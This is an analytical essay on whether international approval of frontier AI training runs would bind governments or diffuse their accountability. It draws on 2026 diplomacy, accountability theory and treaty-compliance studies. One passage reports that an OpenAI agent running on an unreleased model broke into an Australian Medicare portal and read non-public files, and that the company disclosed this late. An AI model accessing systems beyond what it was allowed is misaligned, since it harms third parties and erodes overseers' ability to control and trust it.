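# Whether international authorisation of frontier AI constrains or diffuses national accountability

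## What international authorisation would be, and what exists today

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, which a small number of companies train at great expense. International authorisation, which researchers and campaigners have proposed in several versions, would require anyone training or deploying such a system to get approval from a body that several states had set up together. No such requirement is in force anywhere as of December 2026.

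Every developer already works under some government's law, and that government answers to voters, a parliament, courts and, less reliably, other states for what it permits. International authorisation would add an outside approval, which might constrain the government or give it somebody else to blame. The effect depends largely on what exactly the outside body approves. The proposals differ on this more than the common phrase "an IAEA for AI" suggests (the IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, inspects civilian nuclear programmes).

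### Runs, thresholds and deployment

A training run is the computation in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well on its training data. For the most capable systems, this takes months. Post-training is further training after the main run that shapes how the model behaves. Deployment means putting the model to use, whether by selling access over the internet or by publishing the model itself for anyone to download.

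Researchers define frontier AI differently. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model capable enough to put public safety at risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) defines frontier models mainly by size, as the largest yet in computing power, and adds that they may also threaten national security.

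Developers know the size of a training run before it starts, which helps anyone who must decide in advance whether to authorise it. Size is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and written in powers of ten, so 1e24 is a one followed by twenty-four zeros. Belfield puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2e21 FLOP and GPT-4, two generations later, at 2e25, ten thousand times as much. A compute threshold is the amount of computation above which a legal duty applies. Belfield grants that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then someone may have stolen it or done harm with it. Governments therefore use compute as a stand-in. This works only while more compute keeps producing better models and the biggest runs need huge, visible data centres. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or training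 spread over many sites, would weaken his case.

An approval requirement can apply to a model's training run or to its deployment. An approver who decides before training has only plans and forecasts to assess. Waiting until deployment lets the approver test the finished model, but the model could be stolen before the approver decides.

### What the international body would approve

Sorted by the object of the approval, the proposals fall into four designs.

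- Under direct approval, the developer applies to the international body, which decides on that one project.
- Under state-submitted approval, the developer's government brings the project to the international body and carries out the decision at home.
- Under jurisdictional certification, the international body judges a state's whole regime for regulating AI, and a certified state then licenses its own developers.
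- Under a standards-and-verification design, the body approves nothing. It writes standards, helps states check on one another, and calls them together when a model crosses some line.

Only direct approval and state-submitted approval are international authorisation in the strict sense, because only they let the international body refuse a particular system. Certification authorises models indirectly. A model still needs a licence, but the licence comes from a national regulator that the international body has approved.

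Trager and colleagues give reasons why states with leading developers would resist direct international approval. Other states might gain access to the technology through international inspectors in the laboratories, and a national regulator can react faster when a company breaks the rules. These are reasons to keep an international body away from the companies, but they don't show that a national regulator would be stricter.

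#### The draft treaty on "If Anyone Builds It"

A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It sets out state-submitted approval in enough detail to read as law. The website accompanies a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The treaty would create a new agency, the ISIA, with a Director-General, a Technical Secretariat and an Executive Council. Article IV sorts training runs by size.

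| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 1e22 FLOP | No oversight and no approval |
| 1e22 to 1e24 FLOP | The state reports the run before it starts; the agency can refuse it, monitor it or order a pause |
| Above 1e24 FLOP, or post-training above 1e23 | Ban, unless an exception applies |

The state must report a training run even when the run belongs to a private company. It must hand over all the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP, and let the agency's staff examine the data under supervision. The agency may refuse the run if this access is too poor, which is the only ground for refusal the article spells out. Surprisingly, the article contains no general safety test that a run must pass before it begins. A run can also be approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days. The agency keeps what it learns confidential unless it finds a breach of the treaty.

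The agency would address safety more directly once the run is under way. It could ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour, it could halt that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considered them safe. It would also approve in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make to the training procedure during the run, and the state would report each change made.

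The Executive Council can grant exceptions, by a two-thirds majority, for activities that the Director-General considers safe. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. An exception can permit runs above 1e24 FLOP under the agency's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs in the middle band. The Technical Secretariat can also change the thresholds.

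These thresholds are far below the computation used in current frontier training runs. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 used 20 times the computation at which the ban begins. In 2024, he put the largest runs so far at 1e26 FLOP, 100 times the ban threshold, and thought a run of 2e29 FLOP, 200,000 times the threshold, was possible by 2030. The agency would review runs case by case if they used between five times the computation of GPT-2 and one-twentieth that of GPT-4.

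The draft treaty would therefore ban new models from a company at today's frontier, with two narrow exceptions. The ordinary review would not cover these models, but the Executive Council could permit a kind of activity. Separately, a state that discovers a run above the threshold must halt and report it, and the agency may then let it resume. The Council's vote is therefore the first place to look for who would answer for approving a frontier model under this text, ahead of the technical staff who review the smaller runs.

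#### Certifying the regulator

Trager and colleagues originated the idea of jurisdictional certification for AI. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, and expressly not firms or projects. They model it on the bodies that set common rules for civil aviation, shipping and preventing money laundering. Participating states would enforce the rules through trade, by passing laws against importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to those states. Certification might itself require a state to have such laws. The advantage of this requirement is that states would have to act together to stop enforcing the rules, whereas they normally have to act together to start.

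The plan covers only civilian AI, so it excludes whatever a government builds under its own direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. The organisation could also offer to monitor companies itself, as a service to states that lack the staff. In a state that accepted, the organisation would do much of the work of the regulator it was supposed to certify.

Belfield proposes the same structure but would enforce it through chip imports. An International AI Agency would certify national regimes, and a state without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. Chips are a good choke point because so few companies make them. Many steps in the supply chain have only one to three firms, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has six to 59 manufacturers. Within each country, companies would first notify the regulator of planned frontier training runs,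 later submit a structured case that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually need pre-approval, as they do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. A second decision, based on independent tests, would follow at release.

Belfield's scheme includes a power to reject an individual model, but a national official holds it. The scheme also builds on American export controls. It is hard to see how losing imported chips would affect the United States, which runs those controls and is home to several of the leading developers, so the sanction looks weakest where it would matter most.

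#### Standards without approval

Most of what politicians said about international AI institutions in 2026 used the IAEA as the model. The IAEA inspects nuclear material and reports to states, but national regulators license power stations. When the IAEA finds a violation, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which may or may not act. An AI agency that copied it closely would set standards and verify compliance, and perhaps do some certification.

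### The diplomacy of 2026

On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian Prime Minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish President, Alexander Stubb, launched a short joint statement. Press accounts of who signed it vary. The text on the President of the Republic of Finland's page, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), had 22 names on launch day, from 20 states and the European Commission. Besides the Nordic and Baltic signatories, the list included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. It included none of the five permanent members of the Security Council.

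The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to do their work. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

That is the standards-and-verification design almost word for word. The body would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but nothing in the text would let it stop the model. News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the body to the IAEA, and the comparison fits. Mandatory testing is authorisation only if somebody has the power to act on a bad result, and the statement doesn't name anyone. The statement is also non-binding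 and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out.

France was not on the launch-day list, but its president, Emmanuel Macron, also called for an international AI organisation in September. According to 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект*, he wanted to keep the best models from ending up in the hands of a few people who would decide for all humanity. The left-wing candidate Jean-Luc Mélenchon welcomed the call and grouped it, rather loosely, with proposals from the Pope, China and some twenty other states. Macron's reported remarks left open whether the organisation should approve anything.

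Macron produced something narrower. On 9 November he gathered about fifty participants, most of them by video, and several governments and companies signed a Paris Call for AI security. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reported that they promised a common framework for evaluating models, a public repository of the non-sensitive results, and faster warnings of serious incidents. Developers promised to build in ways to interrupt their systems. Policymakers promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. This is the only passage in the year's diplomacy that directly addresses accountability, and it only promises work on the question. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted that the communiqué has no timetable or sanctions.

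Britain took part in the Paris meeting, as did the United States, represented by its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Neither was among the first states to sign, which were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*. The British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and said he would put AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Libnanews reported no call from either prime minister for a shared power to refuse a model.

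By late November the Paris list had grown to 18 heads of state and government and 11 leaders of the AI industry. FinanzNachrichten's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that Macron gave those numbers in a video message to a summit in Barbados, and added that agreement to the principles should be a condition of market access. The certification proposals also make market access conditional, but Macron's proposal has no certifying body to enforce the condition.

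The Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados closed on 23 November with an appeal from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. He asked member states to work out, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight. It would cover safety tests, standards, transparency, independent checks of advanced models and cross-border reporting of serious incidents. Guterres favoured compatible national approaches over a single global one. The outcome document is only a closing statement by the two hosts, the UN and Barbados. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* described it as a political appeal with no firm funding and no clear list of supporters, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

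The UN secretary-general's envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the framework should help each country build its own capacity to assess and manage risk. According to UN figures reported in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi“*, rich countries have about 500 teams that can respond to AI incidents, and low-income countries have six. Whatever form the framework takes, most of its members would start with very little capacity to check a frontier model themselves.

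The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, was asked whether her government needed an emergency switch to cut off a foreign company's model. She said yes, and that it should be a condition of the purchase. Such a switch would give a small country real control over the model's use on its own soil. However, it would be a national power held by a buyer, and would not affect whether anyone may train the model.

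Nothing in this record is international authorisation. Some of it could lead to such a system if states gave a standards body the right to refuse authorisation, but no group of governments asked for that in 2026.

### Powers already in force

In 2026 the United States, acting alone, exercised stronger control over frontier models than any other state. In April Anthropic, a leading American developer, released its model Mythos to only a limited number of organisations because it judged the model too dangerous to sell widely. It then released a restricted version, Fable 5. The US government soon had that version withdrawn on national-security grounds and approved it at the end of June after Anthropic made changes, according to Sofokleous10's *SOS από δημιουργούς της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks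 to comply with export controls. The magazine described two months in which the administration restricted frontier systems and selectively released them, with few rules and little transparency.

This was effectively authorisation. A government stopped a deployment, then let it go ahead after the developer changed its product. No international body took part, and there was no ordinary licensing procedure with published criteria and a file that outsiders could examine afterwards. Export controls, which govern what may leave the country or reach foreigners, served here as a domestic licence. Any claim that international approval would constrain the American government has to start from the fact that it can already hold up a model when it wants to, on grounds it need not fully explain.

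The US government has also relied on promises. In September President Trump brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as resting mainly on self-regulation. The agreement isn't authorisation, because a company that breaks it loses no permission. In July about 1,100 industry staff, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the government to take a firmer approach by backing an international effort to build the technical and administrative tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Fortune's account emphasises verification and rules that would apply to every company at the same time. An authorising body would need such tools, but the signatories did not ask for one.

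The European Commission is probably the closest thing to an international body with power over particular models. It is the executive of a union of 27 states, and it deals with developers directly rather than through their governments. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 1e25 FLOP, half of what GPT-4 took. The developer must then notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to train or sell the model.

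Once a model is on the market, Article 93 of the Act allows the Commission to request that the developer restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that doesn't comply up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act therefore lets the Commission veto a model after it goes on the market, but gives it no power to authorise one beforehand. A model is lawful until the Commission acts against it, and the Commission's inaction does not count as approval. The Commission's power is also limited to the European market. If it ordered the withdrawal of an American model, the developer could keep training it and selling it elsewhere for as long as the US government allowed.

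## What accountability is, and how an approval requirement can change it

As long as a government can stop a developer, people have reason to ask that government for an explanation when a model does harm. Accountability concerns whether they can insist on one, though politicians use the word for almost anything good about a government.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines accountability more narrowly, for use in studying the European Union, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, which can be an official or a whole organisation, has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum is a specific person or body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. It can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

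Accountability requires all of these parts. A government that publishes its safety tests online is being transparent, but nobody in particular has to examine them. If it consults the public before licensing a model, it lets people take part in the decision, which is different from answering for the decision afterwards. Both the duty to explain and the consequences can be informal, so bad publicity counts as well as a fine. The forum doesn't have to impose the consequences itself. Many auditors can only expose waste, and leave it to parliament to pressure the minister.

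Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences or only reporting and debate. Bovens requires at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only supplying information. A new AI body might be able to call states to a meeting when a model crossed a threshold. On Bovens's definition, those states would be accountable to it only if the other members could also penalise a bad answer, even if just by criticising it publicly.

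O'Kelly and Dubnick (2014) object that this model is too narrow. Their conference paper adds two settings to the forum, the "agora" and the "bazaar", to cover accountability that arises less officially, including in everyday exchanges. They are probably right that people also hold one another to account outside formal structures. But Bovens's list is more useful for comparing a government's position before and after a new approval rule, because a researcher can check for each item on it.

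### Responsibility, liability and blame

People often confuse accountability with responsibility, liability and blame. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a drunken sea captain to separate several meanings of "responsible". Deborah Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* retells it. The captain is responsible in almost every sense, so the differences are easier to see in a story with more people.

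A ferry runs onto rocks at night. The captain had a duty to bring the passengers across safely, but he was asleep. He had left the wheel to a mate he had every reason to trust, but the mate was drunk. The mate wrecked the ship and drowned. The owner has to compensate the passengers under a law that applies even to owners who took every care. Parliament questions the transport minister, who could lose her job over her answers. The newspapers blame the lighthouse keeper, although his light was working.

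The captain had responsibility in advance, which Hart called role responsibility, meaning a duty to see to something because of one's position. The mate is responsible for the outcome because he caused the wreck and was at fault, but he isn't accountable because he is dead and can't be questioned. The owner is liable, meaning it has a legal duty to pay, even though it did nothing wrong. The minister is accountable, though she had no part in sailing the ship and owes the passengers no money. The lighthouse keeper has only the blame, which is other people's opinion and may be mistaken.

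The same separations apply to governments. A government can have a duty to supervise a developer, pay nothing when the developer fails, and still have to answer to its parliament. International approval could change one of these without changing the others.

### The example: a company, a council and two states

Suppose a company in state A wants to train a new frontier system, and A's government favours the project. A treaty requires A's government to submit the plan to a 15-member council on which A has a seat. Training can go ahead only if two-thirds of the members agree, so A needs nine votes besides its own. The council approves, the company trains the system, and the system later damages public services in state B.

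Without the treaty, A's government would simply have let the company go ahead. After the damage, several actors could have to answer.

| Who answers | To whom | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| A's government | Its voters and parliament | Losing office, or a change of policy |
| A's government | Its own courts | A ruling that it acted unlawfully |
| A's government | B's government | Protest, trade measures or an international legal claim |
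| The company | Regulators and courts in A | Fines, damages or an order to stop |
| The company | Parliament, regulators and courts in B | Public criticism, fines or exclusion from the market |
| B's government | Its voters and parliament | Losing office over badly protected services |

Some of these relationships are much weaker in practice than on paper. A case in Australia in 2026 closely resembles the example without a council. At his *Press conference* (2026) in New York on 24 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system. The agent had read non-public files in June, though apparently no personal information. It ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was still evaluating, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite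 at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). An approval requirement that applied only to deployment would have come too late.

OpenAI learned of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, by email to a public address. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney, where the chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. Kwon agreed that the government might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

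So the company explained itself, and a forum questioned and judged it. But the duty to explain was weak. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to report such incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

The legal consequences were weaker still. In September, Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. By November charges seemed less likely, at least according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a republished news story. It said that the agent had broken no existing law, and that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported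 a crime. It also said that OpenAI was unlikely to face consequences.

The Australian government instead addressed future cases by accepting 18 recommendations, including mandatory incident reports and a new regulator that can impose penalties. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* described another recommendation, a possible new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm.

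Australia's government had to answer too. At a senator's request, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. They showed that the agency in charge did not notice OpenAI's warning for almost 36 hours, and that the Prime Minister's office heard of it only after nine days, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported.

The Australian committee could question a company that wanted to do business in Australia, but it could not make the American government attend. American voters probably had little reason to punish their own government over an Australian website. If A's government answers this little to B's public, a council can hardly reduce that accountability further. The council could have more effect on how far A's government answers to its own voters.

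All the relationships in the table can survive the treaty. The council may add several more.

| Who answers | To whom | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| The council | The states that set it up | New leadership, less money or narrower powers |
| The council | B's government | Protest, or B's withdrawal if it belongs to the treaty |
| The governments of the other 14 members | Their own voters and parliaments | Losing office, or stricter instructions for the next vote |
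| A's government | The council | Refusal of its next application, or suspension |
| A's government | Its own parliament, over its application and its vote | Losing office, or closer supervision of later applications |

Depending on the treaty, the council may be both an actor, which has to answer for approving the plan, and a forum, to which A's government may have to answer if the plan turns out to have been misleading. A council that meets in private and gives no reasons may owe nobody an explanation. The council's approval also lets A's government respond to questions it would have faced anyway by saying that at least nine other states agreed.

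### Five possible effects

Comparing A's position with and without the council gives five possible effects.

- Constraint is a change in what A's government does. It might drop the project, or make the company run more tests before applying.
- Blame-shifting moves public blame from A's government to another actor that people can identify, in this case the council.
- Diffusion spreads the decision over so many participants that no forum can properly make any of them answer for it.
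- Relocation moves responsibility to another holder, or accountability to another forum, without reducing the total.
- Multiplication makes the council answer as well, while A's government answers as before.

Blame can shift to the council without accountability relocating there. If A's voters blame the council, they may go easier on their own government at the next election, even though the council may owe them no explanation. Accountability relocates only if the council has to explain the approval to a forum that can question it and act on what it hears.

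Accountability has no unit, so it is hard to say when moving it from one forum to another leaves the total unchanged. A fair test is whether the new forum can learn as much as the old one and impose consequences as serious, which are the two conditions for accountability in *The Concept of Accountability in World Politics and the Use of Force*. Even if the new forum passes this test, some people lose control. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes between answering to the people who granted a power and answering to the people whom its use affects. If A's government answered to B's residents instead of its own voters, B's residents would gain a say over a system that can harm them, and A's voters would lose some control over a government they elected.

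Multiplication involves many participants, each of whom has an identifiable part in the decision and has to explain it. Diffusion also involves many participants, but every member of the council can blame the other fourteen, and outsiders can't work out who contributed what.

The effects can also occur together. The treaty might keep all the formal duties of A's government and add formal duties for the council, which is multiplication. If A's voters then stop questioning their ministers closely because the council approved the project, blame has shifted as well.

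### How an approval can both bind and shield

Constraint concerns what A's government does before any harm occurs, while the other four effects concern who answers for the harm afterwards. Grant and Keohane make a similar distinction between two powers in the US Constitution. They count impeachment as a form of accountability because it penalises an official for something already done, but they don't count the president's veto, which can stop a bill from becoming law. *Accountability and Contracting Out by Global Administrative Bodies* (Ferejohn 2006) likewise emphasises the power to penalise or reward someone afterwards over the power to compel their conduct.

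Bovens describes accountability as looking backwards, but he also lists a forum's veto among the consequences an actor may face, and notes that ministers sometimes have to justify their position to parliament before they negotiate in Brussels. On that reading, A's government would already be answering to the council when it defended its application. It is clearer to treat the council's vote as control, which Bovens considers broader than accountability, and to keep "accountability" for what happens once there is some conduct to explain.

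The same approval can therefore constrain a government and shield it from blame. The council might insist on three months of extra tests that A's government would never have ordered. If the system then damages hospitals in B, A's ministers can say that it passed the toughest review in the world, which is a better excuse than approval by a lax council would give them.

The protection can also weaken the constraint. Bovens, like Grant and Keohane, points out that people in power often behave better because they expect to answer for their conduct later. If A's ministers expect the council to take the blame, they may check the company's plans less carefully. The treaty would then add one safeguard but weaken another, so A could become more or less careful overall.

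### Three hard cases

Suppose the council refuses the plan and A's government, which had supported the project in public, obeys. The refusal constrained the government only if it would otherwise have let the project go ahead. If ministers had already decided to stop the company and only wanted to avoid a quarrel with it, the council gave them somebody to blame. Refusals need explaining too, since the company's investors, and perhaps patients who hoped for new medicines, will ask why the project stopped. The government can point to the council whether it was disappointed or secretly relieved.

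In another version, the council approves the plan because A's government gave it false information. The treaty made A's government write a more persuasive application, but the project went ahead as planned, so the treaty did not change the conduct it was meant to control. The approval gives A's government no real defence, since the council never approved the project that the company carried out. If the lie is discovered, the result is multiplication, because A's government must answer for a second offence and to an additional forum. The council may be blamed for a decision it made in good faith if the lie stays hidden. The outcome depends largely on whether the council can discover the facts for itself. The Australian case is not encouraging, since the government there learned of the breach from the company responsible.

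In this version, the council failed in a duty of its own if it had the right to inspect the company's code and never did. Both it and A's government should then answer. If A's government had honestly passed on false figures from the company, the company would bear most of the fault, although A's parliament could still ask why nobody had checked the figures.

In the ordinary case, everybody tells the truth, the council approves, and A's government could still have said no. The treaty forbids training without approval, but it doesn't oblige A to allow whatever the council approves. A's government made the final decision, so it keeps its share of responsibility for the outcome. Its ministers can cite the approval to show that they followed the treaty, but they still have to explain why they wanted the project. If voters accept the approval as a complete excuse, blame shifts away from the government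 even though it is still responsible for its decision. That responsibility would move only if the treaty obliged A to let the company proceed once the council had approved.

A more modest version of the excuse has some force. If the council employed better testers than A did, A's ministers could reasonably have trusted its judgement on safety. That might make them less at fault, but they would still have to tell parliament why they had relied on the council.

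### What would count as evidence for each effect

Evidence of constraint would have to show that a government intended one thing and did another because of an international body. The best evidence would be internal documents from before the body became involved, or a comparison with similar governments without the requirement. The number of refusals is weak evidence by itself. If a body never refuses an application, it may be approving everything without scrutiny, or governments may be dropping their weakest applications before submitting them.

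Blame-shifting depends on public opinion, so surveys and experiments can measure it. If it works, then after the same failure, people who learn that an international body approved the decision will blame their government less, and the body more, than people who think the government acted alone. A minister's attempt to blame the body is evidence only that she thinks it might shift blame.

To show that an approval requirement has diffused accountability, one would need a case in which an inquiry tried to find out who made a decision and could not make any participant answer for it, although a government acting alone would have had to answer. A large number of participants is not enough to show this on its own.

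To show that accountability had relocated, a researcher would need to find both that either A's government had lost a duty or a forum had lost its hold over that government, and that somebody else had taken over that duty or hold with comparable powers. If nobody had taken it over, accountability would have shrunk.

Accountability would multiply if the international body had to explain itself and could face consequences for its answers, while the national parliament and courts scrutinised their own government as hard as they would have without the approval. Treaty texts and statutes are weak evidence of this, because a parliament may not use the powers it has. A government losing a court case or an election over a decision that an international body had approved would be much better evidence.

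## Whether a required approval binds the developer's government

The treaty in the example forbids A's government to let the company train its system until the council approves. A prohibition on paper may still leave the government's conduct as it was. To conclude that the requirement would bind A's government, one has to accept four premises:

1. Without the treaty, A's government would have let the project go ahead.
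2. The council has the power to refuse, and sometimes uses it.
3. Somebody outside A's government would notice if the company went ahead without approval.
4. Going ahead would cost the government more than the project is worth to it.

If all four premises are true of a project, the council's refusal stops it. The prospect of a refusal can also lead ministers to make the company add tests beforehand, to win over doubtful members. If the first premise is false, the project would have stopped anyway. If any of the others is false, the project goes ahead, perhaps after a delay.

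The third and fourth premises work together. Suppose the project is worth 10 units to A's government, and the penalty for getting caught without approval is 15. A government that weighed only the project's value against the expected penalty would go ahead unless it thought the chance of getting caught was above two-thirds. If the penalty were below 10, even certain detection would not deter it.

### Whether treaties change conduct

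Governments obey most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s several scholars, including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, concluded that international agreements need little enforcement. They attributed most breaches to unclear wording or to governments lacking the means to comply. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted the record of compliance but rejected the conclusion that little enforcement is needed.

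They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestra rehearsals are worth paying for. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by three-quarters, and in a rival district that has not. The counts are about the same, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that an orchestra with little time to rehearse picks easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

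Downs and colleagues use "depth" to mean how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many famous treaties are shallow. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly the existing level. The second left room for each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting gases came before states had ratified the Montreal Protocol. Some agreements are deeper, such as the START treaty, which cut warheads by 40 per cent, but the Soviet Union's collapse makes it hard to say what would have happened without the treaty.

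An AI treaty could be shallow in the same way. If the council approved every project that national governments already wanted to license, compliance would be perfect even though the treaty constrained nobody.

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of a treaty commitment concerns Article VIII of the treaty that created the International Monetary Fund (IMF). States that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports and interest. Members choose whether and when to make this promise, and they can't take it back. The IMF doesn't reward them for making it or punish them for not making it, so any effect probably comes from the promise itself.

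Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used yearly records from 133 members to compare countries that had made the promise with countries that had not. She controlled for economic conditions that tempt governments to restrict payments, such as slow growth and unstable export prices. For otherwise similar countries, the estimated probability of restrictions was 87 per cent without the promise and 69 per cent with it. The difference peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country last used restrictions, and had almost disappeared after six years.

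Simmons attributes the effect to reputation. Investors and traders prefer countries that keep their word, and a government that has just lifted its restrictions has the greatest need to show that it will. Pressure from the IMF explains the effect less well, since countries borrowing from the IMF were more likely to restrict payments than other countries.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the same data, which cover 1967 to 1997, and found a different pattern. Countries that had signed restricted payments in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, and the others in 76 per cent. But the signatories had changed before they signed. Over roughly the four years before signing, the share of them with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, by which point they behaved much like countries that had already signed. IMF staff encouraged members to lift their restrictions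 first and urged them to sign afterwards. Signing might therefore have selected governments that would have avoided restrictions anyway, which is what "screen" means in the title.

Some reasons for signing, such as a finance minister's real commitment to open markets, don't appear in any dataset. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for which states sign, one for restrictions among signatories, and one for restrictions among the rest. Among signatories, the unexplained parts of the decisions to sign and to restrict had a correlation of −0.53, so whatever unmeasured quality led states to sign also made them less likely to restrict. After she allowed for this, signing reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing from the second year on.

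Simmons and Hopkins (2005) agreed in their reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, that the treaty screens, but denied that this is a reason to think it doesn't constrain. A promise that governments would suffer for breaking should attract mainly those that expect to keep it. Those governments may still try harder to keep it in a crisis because they have promised. The early improvement might also be an effect of the treaty, if governments lifted restrictions to be ready to sign.

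Simmons and Hopkins also objected to Von Stein's use of a variable marking the years after signature, which predicts almost perfectly whether a state has signed. Including it means the estimates may not approach the true values, however much data one collects. When Simmons and Hopkins reran her model assuming no hidden selection, the first-year effect rose only from about 10 points to 14. Most of the gap between the two studies therefore seems to come from other modelling choices, such as how to allow for the passage of time.

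Their own method was to match each country that signed with one that had not signed but had a nearly identical record over the previous four years. For the 66 signings, they could choose matches from 1,634 six-year stretches of other countries' histories, and they found good matches for between 42 and 47. To capture the will to liberalise, they also matched on openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. In the year after signature, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4 to 43 points.

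That interval is wide enough to include von Stein's 13 points. Matching also controls only for measured factors, so a minister's private change of mind could still bias its results. If forced to choose, I would say only that the promise probably helped governments through the first shaky years. Nobody has shown that it constrained a government that had really changed its mind, and von Stein concludes that it has little power once the conditions that led a state to sign have changed.

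An AI treaty would face its hardest test in that situation. A's government might sign when it is worried about AI and happy to wait. Five years later, a new government might think a rival is catching up. It would then have to wait for approval when it no longer wanted to, and the IMF data give little reason for confidence that it would comply. If the government instead stays cautious, the first premise fails. The United States, for example, held up Anthropic's models in 2026 without any council telling it to.

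### Whether the council would refuse

The IMF's Executive Board can temporarily approve restrictions that would otherwise break Article VIII. Simmons found in the archives that IMF loans often came with such approvals, and that the IMF very rarely used its formal penalties. One reason she gives for the rarity of penalties is that members who vote to punish another member may worry about being punished themselves later.

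Most members of an AI council would have no frontier developer, so they would have less reason to fear this. But they might have other worries, such as losing access to A's models or chips. A council with a clear legal power to refuse could still approve most of what a powerful member wanted.

If A has a veto, whether the approval requirement still constrains it depends on what happens when the council takes no decision. The UN Security Council can authorise the use of force only by a resolution with nine votes out of 15 and no veto from a permanent member. The United States can therefore use its veto to block resolutions that others want, but not to obtain an authorisation for itself. On an AI council with the same rule, A could stop its rivals' projects but would still need other members' votes for its own.

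The effect reverses if silence counts as approval, as it does in the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It. If a treaty had that rule and also let A veto refusals, A could always get its projects approved by vetoing any refusal and waiting.

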